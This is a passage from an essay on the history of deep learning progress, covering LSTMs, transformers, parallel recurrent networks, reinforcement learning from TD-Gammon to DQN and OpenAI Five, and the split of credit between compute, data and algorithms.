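The sign ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. The gates f, i and o are lists of numbers between 0 and 1, which the network computes from the current word and the previous hidden state. The forget gate f sets how much of the old cell state remains, the input gate i sets how much of the new content c̃ₜ enters, and the output gate o sets how much of the cell state the rest of the network receives. If the forget gate stays at 0.99, about 60% of a training signal remains after traveling back through the cell for 50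 words. In the simple recurrent network, multiplying the signal by the slopes of 50 logistic functions would usually leave almost none of it.

The LSTM of the 2010s differed slightly from the 1997 version. According to *LSTM: A Search Space Odyssey* (Greff, Srivastava and colleagues, 2015), the original had no forget gate, and its training method used only part of the gradient. Schmidhuber's group added the forget gate in 2000 and trained with the full gradient some years later.

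### From small translation systems to Google Translate

Using a neural network for the whole task of translation was also an old idea. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) mentions a 1991 attempt that had limited success. In 1997, two groups in Spain built small systems that could handle only very restricted tasks.

In 2014 Sutskever, a co-author of the 2012 ImageNet paper, and his colleagues at Google used two LSTMs to translate English into French. The first turned an English sentence into a list of 8,000 numbers, and the second turned that list into a French sentence. Each LSTM had four layers of 1,000 cells, and the whole system had 384 million weights. The training set contained 12 million pairs of sentences, with 304 million English and 348 million French words. A single GPU processed 1,700 words a second, so the researchers divided the layers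 among eight GPUs, which raised the speed to 6,300. Training took about ten days.

The number of operations follows from the same kind of count as for AlexNet. Each English word passes through 32 million weights, and each French word passes through 112 million, because the output layer has to score 80,000 possible words. With six operations per weight and seven and a half passes through the data, the total is

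6 × (304 × 32 + 348 × 112) × 10¹² × 7.5 ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

This is about five times AlexNet's total. A workstation of the mid-1990s would have needed some 700 years.

BLEU scores a translation out of 100 by its overlap with human translations. It compares sequences of one to four words and penalises translations that are too short. Phrase-based translation, then the established method, translates short sequences of words and uses statistics to fit them together. On the English–French test, a standard phrase-based system scored 33.3, one LSTM scored 30.6, and five LSTMs with averaged predictions scored 34.8. The best phrase-based system scored 37.0.

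Much of the LSTMs' score came from a simple trick. Sutskever and colleagues reversed the order of the English words but not the French ones, which raised a single network's score from 25.9 to 30.6. Reversal puts the beginnings of the two sentences next to each other, which probably makes the first connections between them easier to learn, even though the average distance between an English word and its French translation stays the same.

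Reversing the words took no extra compute and raised the score by 4.7 points, slightly more than averaging five networks did. Without the reversal, five LSTMs would probably have scored about 30, below the standard phrase-based system. The GPUs and the 12 million sentence pairs made the experiment possible, but they would not have been enough to beat that system without the reversal.

Google's 2016 system was much larger, with eight LSTM layers to encode the source sentence and eight to generate the translation. Training it on 36 million sentence pairs took about six days on 96 GPUs, roughly seven times as many GPU-days as the 2014 network took. A single network scored 39.0, two points above the best phrase-based system. In tests on Google's own data, people rated translations from 0 to 6. For English to Spanish, the phrase-based system averaged 4.89, the LSTM system 5.43 and human translators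 5.50. Across six language directions, the LSTM system closed between 58% and 87% of the gap between the phrase-based system and human translators.

Several recent ideas contributed to this result:

- Attention, which Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio had introduced to translation in 2014, let the writing network look back at every word of the original sentence, so that it no longer depended on a single summary.
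- Residual connections made the depth possible. Without them, Wu and colleagues found that stacks of LSTM layers worked well up to four layers, barely with six and very poorly beyond eight.
- Splitting rare words into common fragments raised the score from 37.9 to 39.0.

Without these ideas, a laboratory with 96 GPUs could have trained a wider network on more sentences, but it would have gained little or nothing from a deeper one. The hardware also limited the design. Reading a sentence in both directions helps a network use the words on either side, but Wu and colleagues did this only in the lowest layer. If every layer had read both ways, each could have started only after the one below had finished, and only two GPUs could have worked at once.

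### Old and new recurrent cells compared

Many researchers proposed improvements to the LSTM cell. Greff and colleagues tested eight changes to the version with a forget gate, each on speech recognition, handwriting recognition and predicting notes in Bach chorales. To compare the variants fairly, they tried 200 random combinations of settings for each variant on each task. The 5,400 runs took almost 15 years of processor time.

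None of the eight variants was significantly better than the standard cell. Removing the forget gate, or the tanh function that limits the cell's output, made results significantly worse on all three tasks. The standard cell was therefore hard to improve by small changes, but the forget gate, one of its two most important parts, was missing from the 1997 version. Schmidhuber was a co-author and had an interest in the LSTM's reputation, but each variant was tuned separately, so this probably did not affect the comparison much.

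Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, asked whether entirely different recurrent cells were better at predicting the next word. One rival was the recurrent highway network of 2016. The other was a cell that a search program had selected from thousands of candidates. Both had beaten LSTMs in published tests on the Penn Treebank, a small collection of news text. Melis and colleagues used an automatic tuner on all three designs, with these perplexities on the test text:

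| Network with about 24 million weights | Penn Treebank, earlier result | Penn Treebank, re-tuned | Wikitext-2, re-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 78.4 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| Cell found by automated search | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

The LSTM moved from last place to first. Its last-place result dates from 2014, and a slightly larger LSTM had already reached 69.0 in 2016 but still trailed both rivals. Melis and colleagues estimate that a one-point difference is reliable, so the LSTM's lead over the automatically designed cell on the Penn Treebank is real but small. On a third dataset, where the networks predicted single characters, the designs performed almost equally well. The best published highway network remained ahead there, though it had trained about ten times as long.

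The winning LSTM combined an old cell with new training methods. It used the same table of word representations for input and output, and a form of dropout that switches off the same units throughout a sequence. Both methods came from 2016 papers, and the LSTM's perplexity rose to 63.2 without the shared table and 64.5 without this form of dropout. As with the re-runs of image networks, better tuning could have been mistaken for a better design. Tuning a single network also took about 1,500 trials, which few laboratories could have run ten years earlier.

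These studies show that the details of the recurrent cell mattered less than researchers had thought. But the studies compared only recurrent networks, mostly on small datasets, so they could not show whether recurrence itself was a good choice.

### The transformer

In 2017 another group at Google removed recurrence altogether. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, presented the transformer, in which words exchange information only through attention. For every word, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The product of one word's query and another word's key measures how relevant the second word is to the first. The formula for all words together is

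Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. The softmax function turns each word's scores into positive weights that add up to one. Each word then receives a weighted average of the values, in which the most relevant words count most.

A recurrent network cannot process the hundredth word until it has processed the first 99, however many processors are available. Attention does not have to follow this order, so a GPU can process all the words at once with a few matrix multiplications. During training, this also works for the sentence that the network has to write, because the correct translation is already available and the program only has to stop each position from using the words after it. However, attention compares every pair of words, so the number of operations per layer grows as n²d for a text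 of n words represented by lists of d numbers, compared with nd² for a recurrent layer. Attention needs fewer operations for ordinary sentences, which are far shorter than the 512 or 1,024 words at which the two would be equal in these networks, but more for very long texts.

The table compares the transformer with the earlier systems on the English–French test.

| System | Training | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
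| One LSTM, 2014 | 8 GPUs, about 10 days | 30.6 |
| Average of five LSTMs, 2014 | five such runs | 34.8 |
| Best phrase-based system, 2014 | | 37.0 |
| One Google LSTM network, 2016 | 96 GPUs, about 6 days | 39.0 |
| One transformer, 2017 | 8 GPUs, 3.5 days | 41.8 |

Vaswani and colleagues estimated that their transformer used 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, about a sixth of what one of Google's LSTM networks used on the same 36 million sentence pairs. For English to German, a smaller transformer scored 27.3 with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations, while the LSTM network scored 24.6 with seven times as many. A larger dataset or a longer training run cannot explain the improvement, because the transformer used the same data and less compute. The comparison does not isolate the effect of removing recurrence, because the transformer also had layer normalisation and a different training procedure. But it is much stronger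 evidence for the importance of ideas than the comparisons between recurrent cells.

Google's LSTM system already had two of the transformer's parts, attention and residual connections. The new idea was mainly that a network with these parts could do without recurrence, and it became more useful as more hardware became available. *Scaling Neural Machine Translation*, a 2018 paper on parallel training, reports that a large transformer trained on 128 GPUs in less than nine hours and scored 43.2 on the English–French test. Training on 16 machines was only about ten times as fast as on one.

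*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) compared how well LSTMs and transformers predicted the next token in 1,024-token passages of web text. With equal numbers of weights, the LSTMs did as well as the transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but worse on later ones. An LSTM has to compress everything it has read into a state of fixed size, whereas a transformer can look up any earlier token directly.

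The shape of a transformer mattered far less. Kaplan and colleagues found that a transformer with six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss (the average prediction error) of one with 48 narrower layers. When they compared transformers with LSTMs, they held the number of weights constant, not the compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues later measured compute directly in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) and found that the transformer's advantage over a tuned LSTM grows with scale.

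### Recurrent networks rebuilt for parallel training

Transformers become expensive on long texts, and this has led researchers to return to recurrent networks. Feng, Tung and colleagues (2024), in *Were RNNs All We Needed?*, simplified the LSTM until it could train in parallel. They made the gates depend only on the current word, not on the previous hidden state, and removed the tanh functions and the output gate. One line remains:

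hₜ = fₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ h̃ₜ

The network can now compute every fₜ, iₜ and h̃ₜ in advance, because none of them depends on an earlier state. Each step has the form v → av + b, and two such steps in a row make another step of the same form:

a₂(a₁v + b₁) + b₂ = (a₂a₁)v + (a₂b₁ + b₂)

A GPU can therefore combine neighbouring steps in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on. A text of 1,024 words takes about ten rounds instead of 1,024 sequential steps. This method, the parallel scan, is older than the LSTM. Danny Hillis, who designed the Connection Machine, published a version with Guy Steele in 1986. Researchers in the 1990s could in principle have designed such a recurrent network, but the parallel scan would not have made it train faster on an ordinary processor of the time.

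Feng and colleagues describe the simplified network as surprisingly competitive with transformers. It has 15% to 38% as many weights as a comparable LSTM layer, and it lacks the output tanh that Greff and colleagues had found to be critical. They had suggested that the tanh matters because the cell state can otherwise grow without limit. For tasks where this is a problem, Feng and colleagues scale the two gates to add up to one, which has a similar effect.

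Hochreiter's own group redesigned the cell in a different way. Pöppel, Prudnikova and colleagues (2024), in *xLSTM*, list three faults of the LSTM: it has trouble replacing a stored value when a better one appears, its memory is too small, and it cannot train in parallel. They introduced two new cells. One, the sLSTM, keeps the connections from one hidden state to the next and so still has to work through a text in order. The other, the mLSTM, drops those connections and replaces the list of cell values with a matrix:

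Cₜ = fₜ Cₜ₋₁ + iₜ vₜkₜᵀ

The newer network stores a value v under a key k, and a query retrieves the value later, much as in a transformer. This way of storing pairs has precedents from before 1997, including a 1992 network by Schmidhuber. The newer network keeps the LSTM's gated, additive update, but its gates no longer depend on the previous state, which is what made the LSTM fully recurrent.

Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, then compared networks made entirely of mLSTM cells with transformers in 672 training runs. The networks had between 80 million and 7 billion weights, and the largest runs used 8.5 × 10²² operations. At equal compute, xLSTM had the lower loss throughout this range. Beck and colleagues attribute this to the recurrent step, which needs less compute and so leaves more for a larger network. They used a single training recipe from earlier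 work on xLSTM, which may have put the transformers at a disadvantage. Several of the researchers, including Hochreiter, also work for NXAI, the company that develops xLSTM. Still, the result makes it doubtful that every form of recurrence must fall behind at scale.

*ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025), from Apple, is the work closest to a re-run of the old LSTM. It kept gates that depend on the previous state and found another way to train in parallel, which treats the states at all positions as unknowns in one large system of equations. The program starts with a guess, replaces the equations with linear approximations, solves those with a parallel scan and repeats the process from the improved guess. Three rounds were enough, and the method was up to 665 times as fast as processing the words in order.

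Danieli and colleagues' adapted LSTM, with 7 billion weights, reached a perplexity comparable to that of a transformer of similar size. They had to restrict the weights that connect one state to the next, because with full matrices the computation needed to combine two steps would grow with the cube of the number of units. Their network therefore differs from the LSTM of 2014, but the result suggests that slow training limited the old design more than its gates did.

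Newer work has concentrated on enlarging the memory and mixing recurrence with attention. In *M²RNN*, Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026) conclude that state size had limited recurrent networks with non-linear updates. They give their network a matrix memory and alternate its recurrent layers with attention layers. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) describes two other hybrid language models, Olmo Hybrid and Qwen3-Next. Olmo Hybrid, which has 7 billion weights, replaces most of the attention layers with recurrent layers called Gated DeltaNet.

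Adding attention still helps, though sometimes only a little. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) reports an average score of 53.1% on common-sense tests for a purely recurrent network and 54.0% for a version that also has attention over the most recent 2,000 or so tokens. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) examines how such mixed models find information from earlier in a text. The recurrent layers help to work out what to look for, but the attention layers look it up, the task at which the LSTMs of 2020 had fallen behind.

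## Reinforcement learning after 2012

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by acting and receiving rewards, such as a rise in a game's score. Nobody gives it the correct action, whereas a translation network learns from a fixed set of sentences with their correct translations. The reward may also come long after the action that earned it. Researchers first had great success training neural networks with reinforcement learning in 1992, then mostly failed to repeat it for two decades. In 2013 the London company DeepMind succeeded with Atari video games.

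### Learning from reward

DeepMind's program used Q-learning, which estimates, for every situation s and action a, the total future reward Q(s, a) the program can expect if it takes that action and plays as well as possible afterwards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a constant γ, slightly below one. If γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its value.

Suppose the program takes action a in situation s, receives reward r and ends up in situation s′. It then updates its estimate:

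Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here α is a small positive number, and the maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′. The target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), is partly an estimate, so over many updates information about a reward spreads back to the situations that led to it. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes picks one at random to keep discovering alternatives.

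If the program can store a separate number for every situation and action, Q-learning converges on the right values. A video game has far too many possible screens for this, so a neural network has to estimate Q for screens it has never seen. The weights w then change by

Δw = α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′; w) − Q(s, a; w)] ∂Q(s, a; w)/∂w

This is much like ordinary training, except that each adjustment to the weights also changes the target, whereas the correct label for a photograph stays fixed. Successive examples are also nearly identical, because one frame of a game resembles the next. Errors can compound until the weights grow without limit.

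### TD-Gammon and the attempts to repeat it

The 1992 success was in backgammon. Tesauro (1992), in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, described a network that learned the game by playing against itself, and later developed it into a program called TD-Gammon. The network had one hidden layer and estimated the chances of each outcome from a given position. To choose a move, the program scored every position it could reach and took the best. It learned by a rule from Richard Sutton, who later wrote *The Bitter Lesson*:

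Δw = α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) Σₖ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∂Yₖ/∂w

where Yₜ is the network's estimate at step t and the sum runs over all steps up to t. The rule moves each estimate towards the next one, and the last estimate towards the actual result. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly a correction also reaches positions from earlier in the game.

TD-Gammon's network began with random weights, and its first games could last several thousand moves, compared with 50 or 60 between people. Tesauro (1995) reports in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* that after 200,000 games, a network with 40 hidden units played about as well as Neurogammon, an earlier program trained on experts' games. The network's only input was the number of pieces at each point, whereas Neurogammon also used hand-designed features. When Tesauro added those features and trained for longer, the program approached the level of the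 best human players. One version lost a 40-game session against a former world champion by one point.

In 1992, larger networks already played better: those with 10, 20 and 40 hidden units won 51%, 56% and 60% of their games against a standard opponent. Training took little compute by later standards. With about 20 legal moves per turn, 55 turns per game and 200,000 games, there were about 220 million positions to score. At two operations per weight and some 8,000 weights, that is roughly 3.5 × 10¹² operations, not counting the weight updates.

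Similar attempts at chess, Go and checkers did much worse. Tesauro suggested several reasons why backgammon was unusually suitable. The dice force the program to explore many positions and help ensure that even random games end. They also mean that a small change in position usually changes the chance of winning only slightly. A program that evaluates positions with a simple weighted sum of the pieces' positions already plays better than a typical beginner, which gives the network a good start. In chess, a piece's value depends much more on where the other pieces are.

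In *Why did TD-Gammon Work?* (1996), Pollack and Blair argued that TD-Gammon's learning method had not been essential to its success. They added random noise to a network's 3,980 weights, played the altered network against the original, and moved the original's weights slightly towards the altered ones if the altered network won most of the games. Their best players won about 45% of games against the standard opponent. In *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"* (1998), Tesauro replied that an almost identical network trained with Sutton's rule won 56%, and that this difference was about as large as the one between an average player and a world-class one. When he repeated their experiment, the weights stayed so small that the network computed little more than a weighted sum. The exchange suggests that backgammon was easy enough for a crude method to learn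 something, but that a better learning rule made a large difference.

By the late 1990s, researchers had shown that Q-learning could diverge when combined with a neural network. Parr (2025) says in his lecture slides, *DQN and Atari Games*, that in the 20 years after TD-Gammon, attempts to combine reinforcement learning with neural networks often failed. Most of the field went back to linear methods with hand-designed features.

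Some work on neural networks continued, and in 2005 Martin Riedmiller introduced a more stable procedure called neural fitted Q-iteration. The program stores its experiences, computes targets for all of them with the current network, and trains the network on those fixed targets before computing new ones. *Neural Fitted Q Iteration* reports that the method learned good control policies on three benchmark problems from reasonably little experience. But every update used all the stored experiences, so the computation per update grew as more were collected.

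### How DeepMind's program learned Atari games

Riedmiller also co-authored DeepMind's first Atari paper. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a convolutional network, which they called a deep Q-network (DQN), on the screen images of seven games. It took the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, and estimated Q for each possible action. It had two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 256 units, all with ReLUs. The design and settings were the same for every game. DQN beat all earlier learning methods on six of the seven games and an expert human player on three.

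DQN's main departure from TD-Gammon was experience replay. The program stores each step as a record of the situation, action, reward and next situation. After every action, it trains on 32 records drawn at random from the last million. This keeps neighbouring frames from dominating an update and lets the network learn from the same experience several times. Replay also averages over the program's earlier behaviour. Without it, a program that is currently mostly moving left would train mostly on what happens on the left of the screen.

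Replay was about as old as Q-learning, which was 23 years old at the time of the Atari success, according to Wissner-Gross's essay for Edge. Long-Ji Lin tested replay with Q-learning in the early 1990s. *Self-Improvement Based on Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (Lin, 1991) lists it among three extensions that made learning faster and in many cases improved the final result. *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (Lin, 1992) is a longer study. Lin's program used a simple network and received a short description of each situation, not raw images.

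DeepMind's 2015 paper in Nature, *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, extended DQN to 49 games and added a target network. This is a second copy of the network that computes the targets. Its weights w⁻ stay fixed for thousands of updates before the program copies the current weights into it:

Δw = α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′; w⁻) − Q(s, a; w)] ∂Q(s, a; w)/∂w

The target now changes only occasionally. Parr describes both replay and the target network as steps towards Riedmiller's procedure. Small random batches keep the computation per update constant, however many records the program has stored.

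DQN needed surprisingly little computation compared with AlexNet. The 2013 network performs about 3 million multiply-adds for one input. Training takes three times as much as a forward pass, and computing the target takes one more. With batches of 32 and about 5 million updates, the total for one game is

3 × 10⁶ × 2 × 4 × 32 × 5 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP

This is less than 1% of the computation used to train AlexNet. A mid-1990s workstation would have needed a little over a year to do it, compared with 150 years for AlexNet. The 2015 version, which had a larger network and trained for longer, needed about eight times as much computation as the earlier one.

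Memory would have been a greater obstacle. At one byte per pixel, a million frames of 84 by 84 pixels take up about 7 gigabytes, as much memory as 55 nodes of the 1997 supercomputer ASCI Red. A smaller store of frames might have been enough for one simple game, but Lin could not have used replay on video as DeepMind did.

A lack of compute therefore explains less of the delay in reinforcement learning than in image recognition. But DeepMind also benefited indirectly from the hardware behind AlexNet. It used the AlexNet project's GPU code for convolution and cited recent successes in vision and speech as its reason for trying deep networks, and a researcher in 1995 would have had neither the code nor those successes.

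### What happens without replay or the target network

The Nature paper included an ablation of replay and the target network on five games. It also replaced the convolutional network with a linear model that kept both devices. Brunskill (2022), in *Lecture 6*, reproduces the scores:

| Game | Network with neither | Target network only | Replay only | Both | Linear model with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
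| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 | 3 |
| Enduro | 29 | 141 | 831 | 1,006 | 62 |
| River Raid | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,102 | 7,447 | 2,345 |
| Seaquest | 275 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 | 656 |
| Space Invaders | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 | 301 |

In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, removing replay reduced the score from 317 to 10. Random play scores about 2. In the other four games, removing replay reduced scores by 61% to 86%. Removing the target network had a smaller effect than removing replay in most games, but a larger one in Seaquest.

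Replay, an idea more than 20 years old, was therefore essential to DQN, at least in this form. Without it, the same GPUs, games and network would have produced almost no progress in Breakout, so replay's age does not show that DQN owed its success to modern resources. Each version trained for only a fifth as long as the main DQN, so the table does not rule out slow progress later, but the gaps are very large.

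The deep network was just as necessary in these tests. Brunskill remarks that a deep network alone sometimes did worse than the linear model, but the linear model had replay and a target network. When the deep network had them too, it scored between three and a hundred times as much as the linear model. In Breakout, neither the deep network nor these two techniques achieved anything without the other, so dividing the credit between them would not mean much.

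Later refinements brought smaller gains. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) reports that DQN improved on 41 of 49 games when it replayed the most informative experiences more often, instead of drawing them all with equal probability.

### Hand-designed features with as much training

The linear model in the Nature paper had to work from pixels. In *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015) asked how well a linear method could do with better features. They pointed out that DeepMind had compared DQN with older linear methods trained on far less data.

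They started from features that record which colours appear in each region of the screen, and added three properties of DQN's network:

- Features for the relative positions of two colours, such as a yellow pixel three tiles below a red one, work wherever the pair appears. They beat four earlier feature sets in 41 of 53 games with the same amount of training.
- Comparing the current screen with the one five frames before reveals movement. This improved the average score in 40 of 49 games.
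- Grouping neighbouring pixels of one colour into "blobs" gives a crude way to detect objects. The resulting features did better than both previous versions in 29 of 49 games.

The final set had almost 115 million possible features, although most never occurred. Each of 24 runs per game trained on 200 million frames, the same number as DQN. The middle run beat DQN's published score in 21 of 49 games, and the best run did so in 32. Liang and colleagues judged their method competitive but "likely slightly worse overall". DQN still scored much higher in some games, including Breakout.

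The comparison may favour DQN, because DeepMind ran it once per game and reported the best score from any point in training. Reporting the best score can hide a later collapse in performance, which Liang and colleagues saw even with their linear method. On an ordinary processor, their program made 56 to 300 decisions a second, compared with about five for DQN.

Their program used neither replay nor a target network. It learned with Sarsa(λ), a relative of Q-learning that is less likely to diverge with linear features. Playing Atari games therefore didn't require replay, which DQN used to keep its network's training stable. Their result shows that earlier computers could have played many of these games with the right features, but the researchers found some of those features only by studying what DQN's network could represent. A deep network also finds features for a new task by itself, which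 mattered more as researchers moved on from Atari's simple graphics.

### Old methods run on many processors

Evolution strategies, which date from the 1960s, avoid Q-learning's moving targets altogether. They treat a whole game as one trial. The program makes n copies of a network with weights θ, adds different random noise εᵢ to each, and lets every copy play. It then moves the weights towards the noise that produced high scores:

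θ ← θ + α · (1/nσ) Σ Fᵢ εᵢ

where Fᵢ is the score of copy i and σ sets the size of the noise. No backpropagation is necessary. This is close to the method Pollack and Blair used for backgammon, and Tesauro had suggested in 1998 that several thousand weights might be too many to evolve by random changes, or that it might simply take too long.

In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Salimans, Ho and colleagues at OpenAI used evolution strategies to train networks with over a million weights. Training a simulated humanoid to walk took 11 hours on 18 processor cores and 10 minutes on 1,440, so 80 times as many cores made training about 66 times as fast. On Atari games, an hour of training on 720 cores gave results comparable to those of A3C, a 2016 DeepMind method, after a day on 32 cores. The evolved networks did better than A3C in 23 games and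 worse in 28.

The two Atari runs used about the same number of core-hours, so the main advantage of evolution strategies was that they divide well among many machines. All the machines can generate the same random noise in advance, so each has to send the others only its score. Even a cluster with slow connections, such as Bunyip, would have had little trouble with this. But the method also relied partly on a new idea, as Salimans and colleagues found it brittle without a recent form of normalisation that makes the networks' responses vary more with what is on the screen.

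*Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) used an even simpler genetic algorithm. In each generation the program keeps the best networks, copies them with random changes and discards the rest. It evolved networks with more than 4 million weights, and trained one on an Atari game in about an hour on 720 cores or four hours on a single desktop computer, compared with more than a week for DQN. On 13 games its results were roughly as good as those of DQN, A3C and evolution strategies, each of which was best at some games. Random search, which tries many networks without improving any of them, beat DQN in a few games, which suggests that some Atari games are easier than they look, as backgammon is.

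The genetic algorithm was trained on a billion frames per game, five times as many as DQN. That is over six months of continuous play, and the 720 cores generated it within an hour. With a simulator, a laboratory can get more data just by using more processors, but more processors would not have labelled ImageNet. Tesauro had already noted that a simulated game offers "potentially unlimited" experience, whereas a program that learns to trade shares has only past market data. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether compute or data was the bottleneck for games, though the distinction still applies to robots that learn in the real world.

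OpenAI tested how far existing methods could go with a very large amount of simulated experience. Its program OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five compete for around 45 minutes and see only part of the map. In April 2019 it defeated the reigning world champions, under rules that limited the choice of characters. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a network built around an LSTM with 4,096 units. The network learned from about 45,000 years of play against itself, gathered over ten months. Training took roughly 770 petaflop/s-days, or 6.7 × 10²² operations, about 140,000 times as many as AlexNet.

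The learning algorithm, PPO, was two years old and designed for general use. OpenAI wrote during the project that most researchers, including its own, had expected such long games to need fundamentally new methods. This is one of the clearest cases in which experts believed that a new idea was missing and scale proved sufficient, although the team did not rely on scale alone. It also gave extra rewards for intermediate achievements and changed the program repeatedly during training. The team later trained a new network from scratch with the final settings. After two months, using about a fifth of the compute, the new network beat OpenAI Five in 98% of games, so what the team had learned along the way reduced the compute needed by at least a factor of five.

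### Simpler ways to keep training stable

Later research made DQN's replay and target network unnecessary. In *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024) proved that layer normalisation, together with a penalty on large weights, can keep temporal difference learning from diverging. This small idea let them remove the target network from Q-learning. They also removed replay, largely because a GPU could play many copies of a game at once, which gave each batch varied situations without a store of old ones. Their version ran up to 50 times as fast as DQN and competed with much more complicated methods.

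Parallel simulation was not necessary either. In *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, Elsayed, Vasan and Mahmood (2024) trained networks on one experience at a time and discarded each after a single update, as TD-Gammon had done. Earlier deep networks usually failed under these conditions. Theirs succeeded on Atari games and simulated robots using layer normalisation, starting weights that were mostly zero, rescaled inputs and rewards, a limit on how far one update can change a prediction, and traces like those in Sutton's old rule. These techniques require little computation, and most would have run on a 1990s workstation. This suggests that at least some of the failures after TD-Gammon happened because researchers lacked ideas about how to keep training stable. The experiments do not show how many, because they used modern networks and tuning.

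Stability also affects whether a larger network helps. Networks for reinforcement learning typically had only two to five layers, long after vision researchers had passed 100. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Javali and colleagues, 2025) trained networks with up to 1,024 layers to reach goals in simulated movement tasks. Depth improved performance by a factor of 2 to 50, and in some tasks the improvement came suddenly at a certain depth. The networks needed residual connections and layer normalisation. They learned by distinguishing situations that the program later reached from ones it did not, which resembles classification and needs no hand-designed reward. More conventional methods gained little from the extra layers, so a laboratory that had only bought more compute for them might have concluded that depth was useless.

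Researchers have since applied evolution strategies to language models, which have about a thousand times as many weights as the networks of 2017. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) adjusted models with billions of weights using only 30 random variations per step, and did better than standard reinforcement learning on an arithmetic puzzle. So few variations probably suffice because the models have already learned a great deal from text. They would be much less likely to suffice if training started from random weights.

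Testing more variations takes a lot of computation, since each one normally needs its own noise for every weight. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) makes the noise for each table of weights by multiplying two narrow tables of random numbers. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the simplest version needs 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. The GPU can then process many variations together, which made training about a hundred times as fast for models with a billion weights.

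## Statistical estimates of the shares of compute, data and algorithms

The experiments described so far each compared a handful of networks. Several groups have instead collected published results for a hundred or more networks and estimated statistically how much of the improvement came from compute, data and ideas (called "algorithms" in this literature). These results all date from 2012 or later, so the estimates show what drove progress once the revival was under way and are evidence about its cause only by analogy.

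### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

These studies measure ideas by how much compute they save. If an old method needs C operations to reach some level of performance and a new method needs only C/f(C), Gundlach and colleagues call f(C) the new method's compute-equivalent gain. In the AlexNet team's small test, ReLUs had a gain of 6, meaning they needed a sixth of the compute used by the older units.

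Effective compute is the actual compute multiplied by the gain. If a laboratory uses ten times as many operations as before and adopts a method with a gain of 6, its effective compute is 60 times as large. On a logarithmic scale, the extra operations account for 56% of the increase and the method for 44%.

The split between compute, data and algorithms has a single answer only if the gain from an algorithm is the same at every scale. Some gains also have no finite equivalent in compute. Batch normalisation made the Inception network with logistic units learn, and if no amount of extra training would have done the same, its gain is one of these.

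### Sharing credit with Shapley values

The credit each factor receives depends on which one we add first, so the Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages each factor's contribution over all possible orders. It can be applied to Karpathy's re-run of the 1989 digit network, because he measured all four combinations of old and new methods with small and large training sets. The error was 4.09% with neither improvement, 1.59% with new methods alone, 2.74% with more data alone and 1.25% with both.

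| Order | Fall due to methods | Fall due to data |
|---|---|---|
| Methods first | 2.50 points | 0.34 points |
| Data first | 1.49 points | 1.35 points |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **about 2.00 points** | **about 0.84 points** |

Methods get about 70% of the total fall of 2.84 points. If we count in factors instead of points, they get 73%.

The rule has some attractive properties, such as shares that always add up to the total and equal shares for two factors that contribute equally. But it is still a convention for dividing credit, and a factor with a 10% share may have been harder to replace than one with a 70% share. The result also depends on how we classify the changes beforehand. For example, we count Karpathy's shifted images as a method here.

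Adding compute as a third factor gives six orders in which the factors can be updated and eight combinations of old and new. Karpathy could run all four of his combinations on a laptop, but nobody has trained modern vision networks for all eight. Researchers therefore fit a formula to the existing networks and use it to predict results for the missing combinations.

### Image recognition after AlexNet

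Hernandez and Brown rebuilt 15 popular image networks and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. The compute required fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. Chips that doubled in speed every two years would have become 11 times faster over the same period.

The estimate depends heavily on the choice of AlexNet's accuracy as the standard. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated how fast the compute required to reach several levels of accuracy fell. The required compute halved every 7.7 months for an accuracy of 60%, every 5.4 months for 84% and in less than a month for 88%. Newer ideas save little compute on an easy target because an old network can reach it with a moderate amount extra, whereas on a hard target the old network may need an enormous amount or may never reach it.

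To avoid choosing a target, Erdil and Besiroglu built on a collection of 124 published vision networks and fitted this formula for accuracy on ImageNet:

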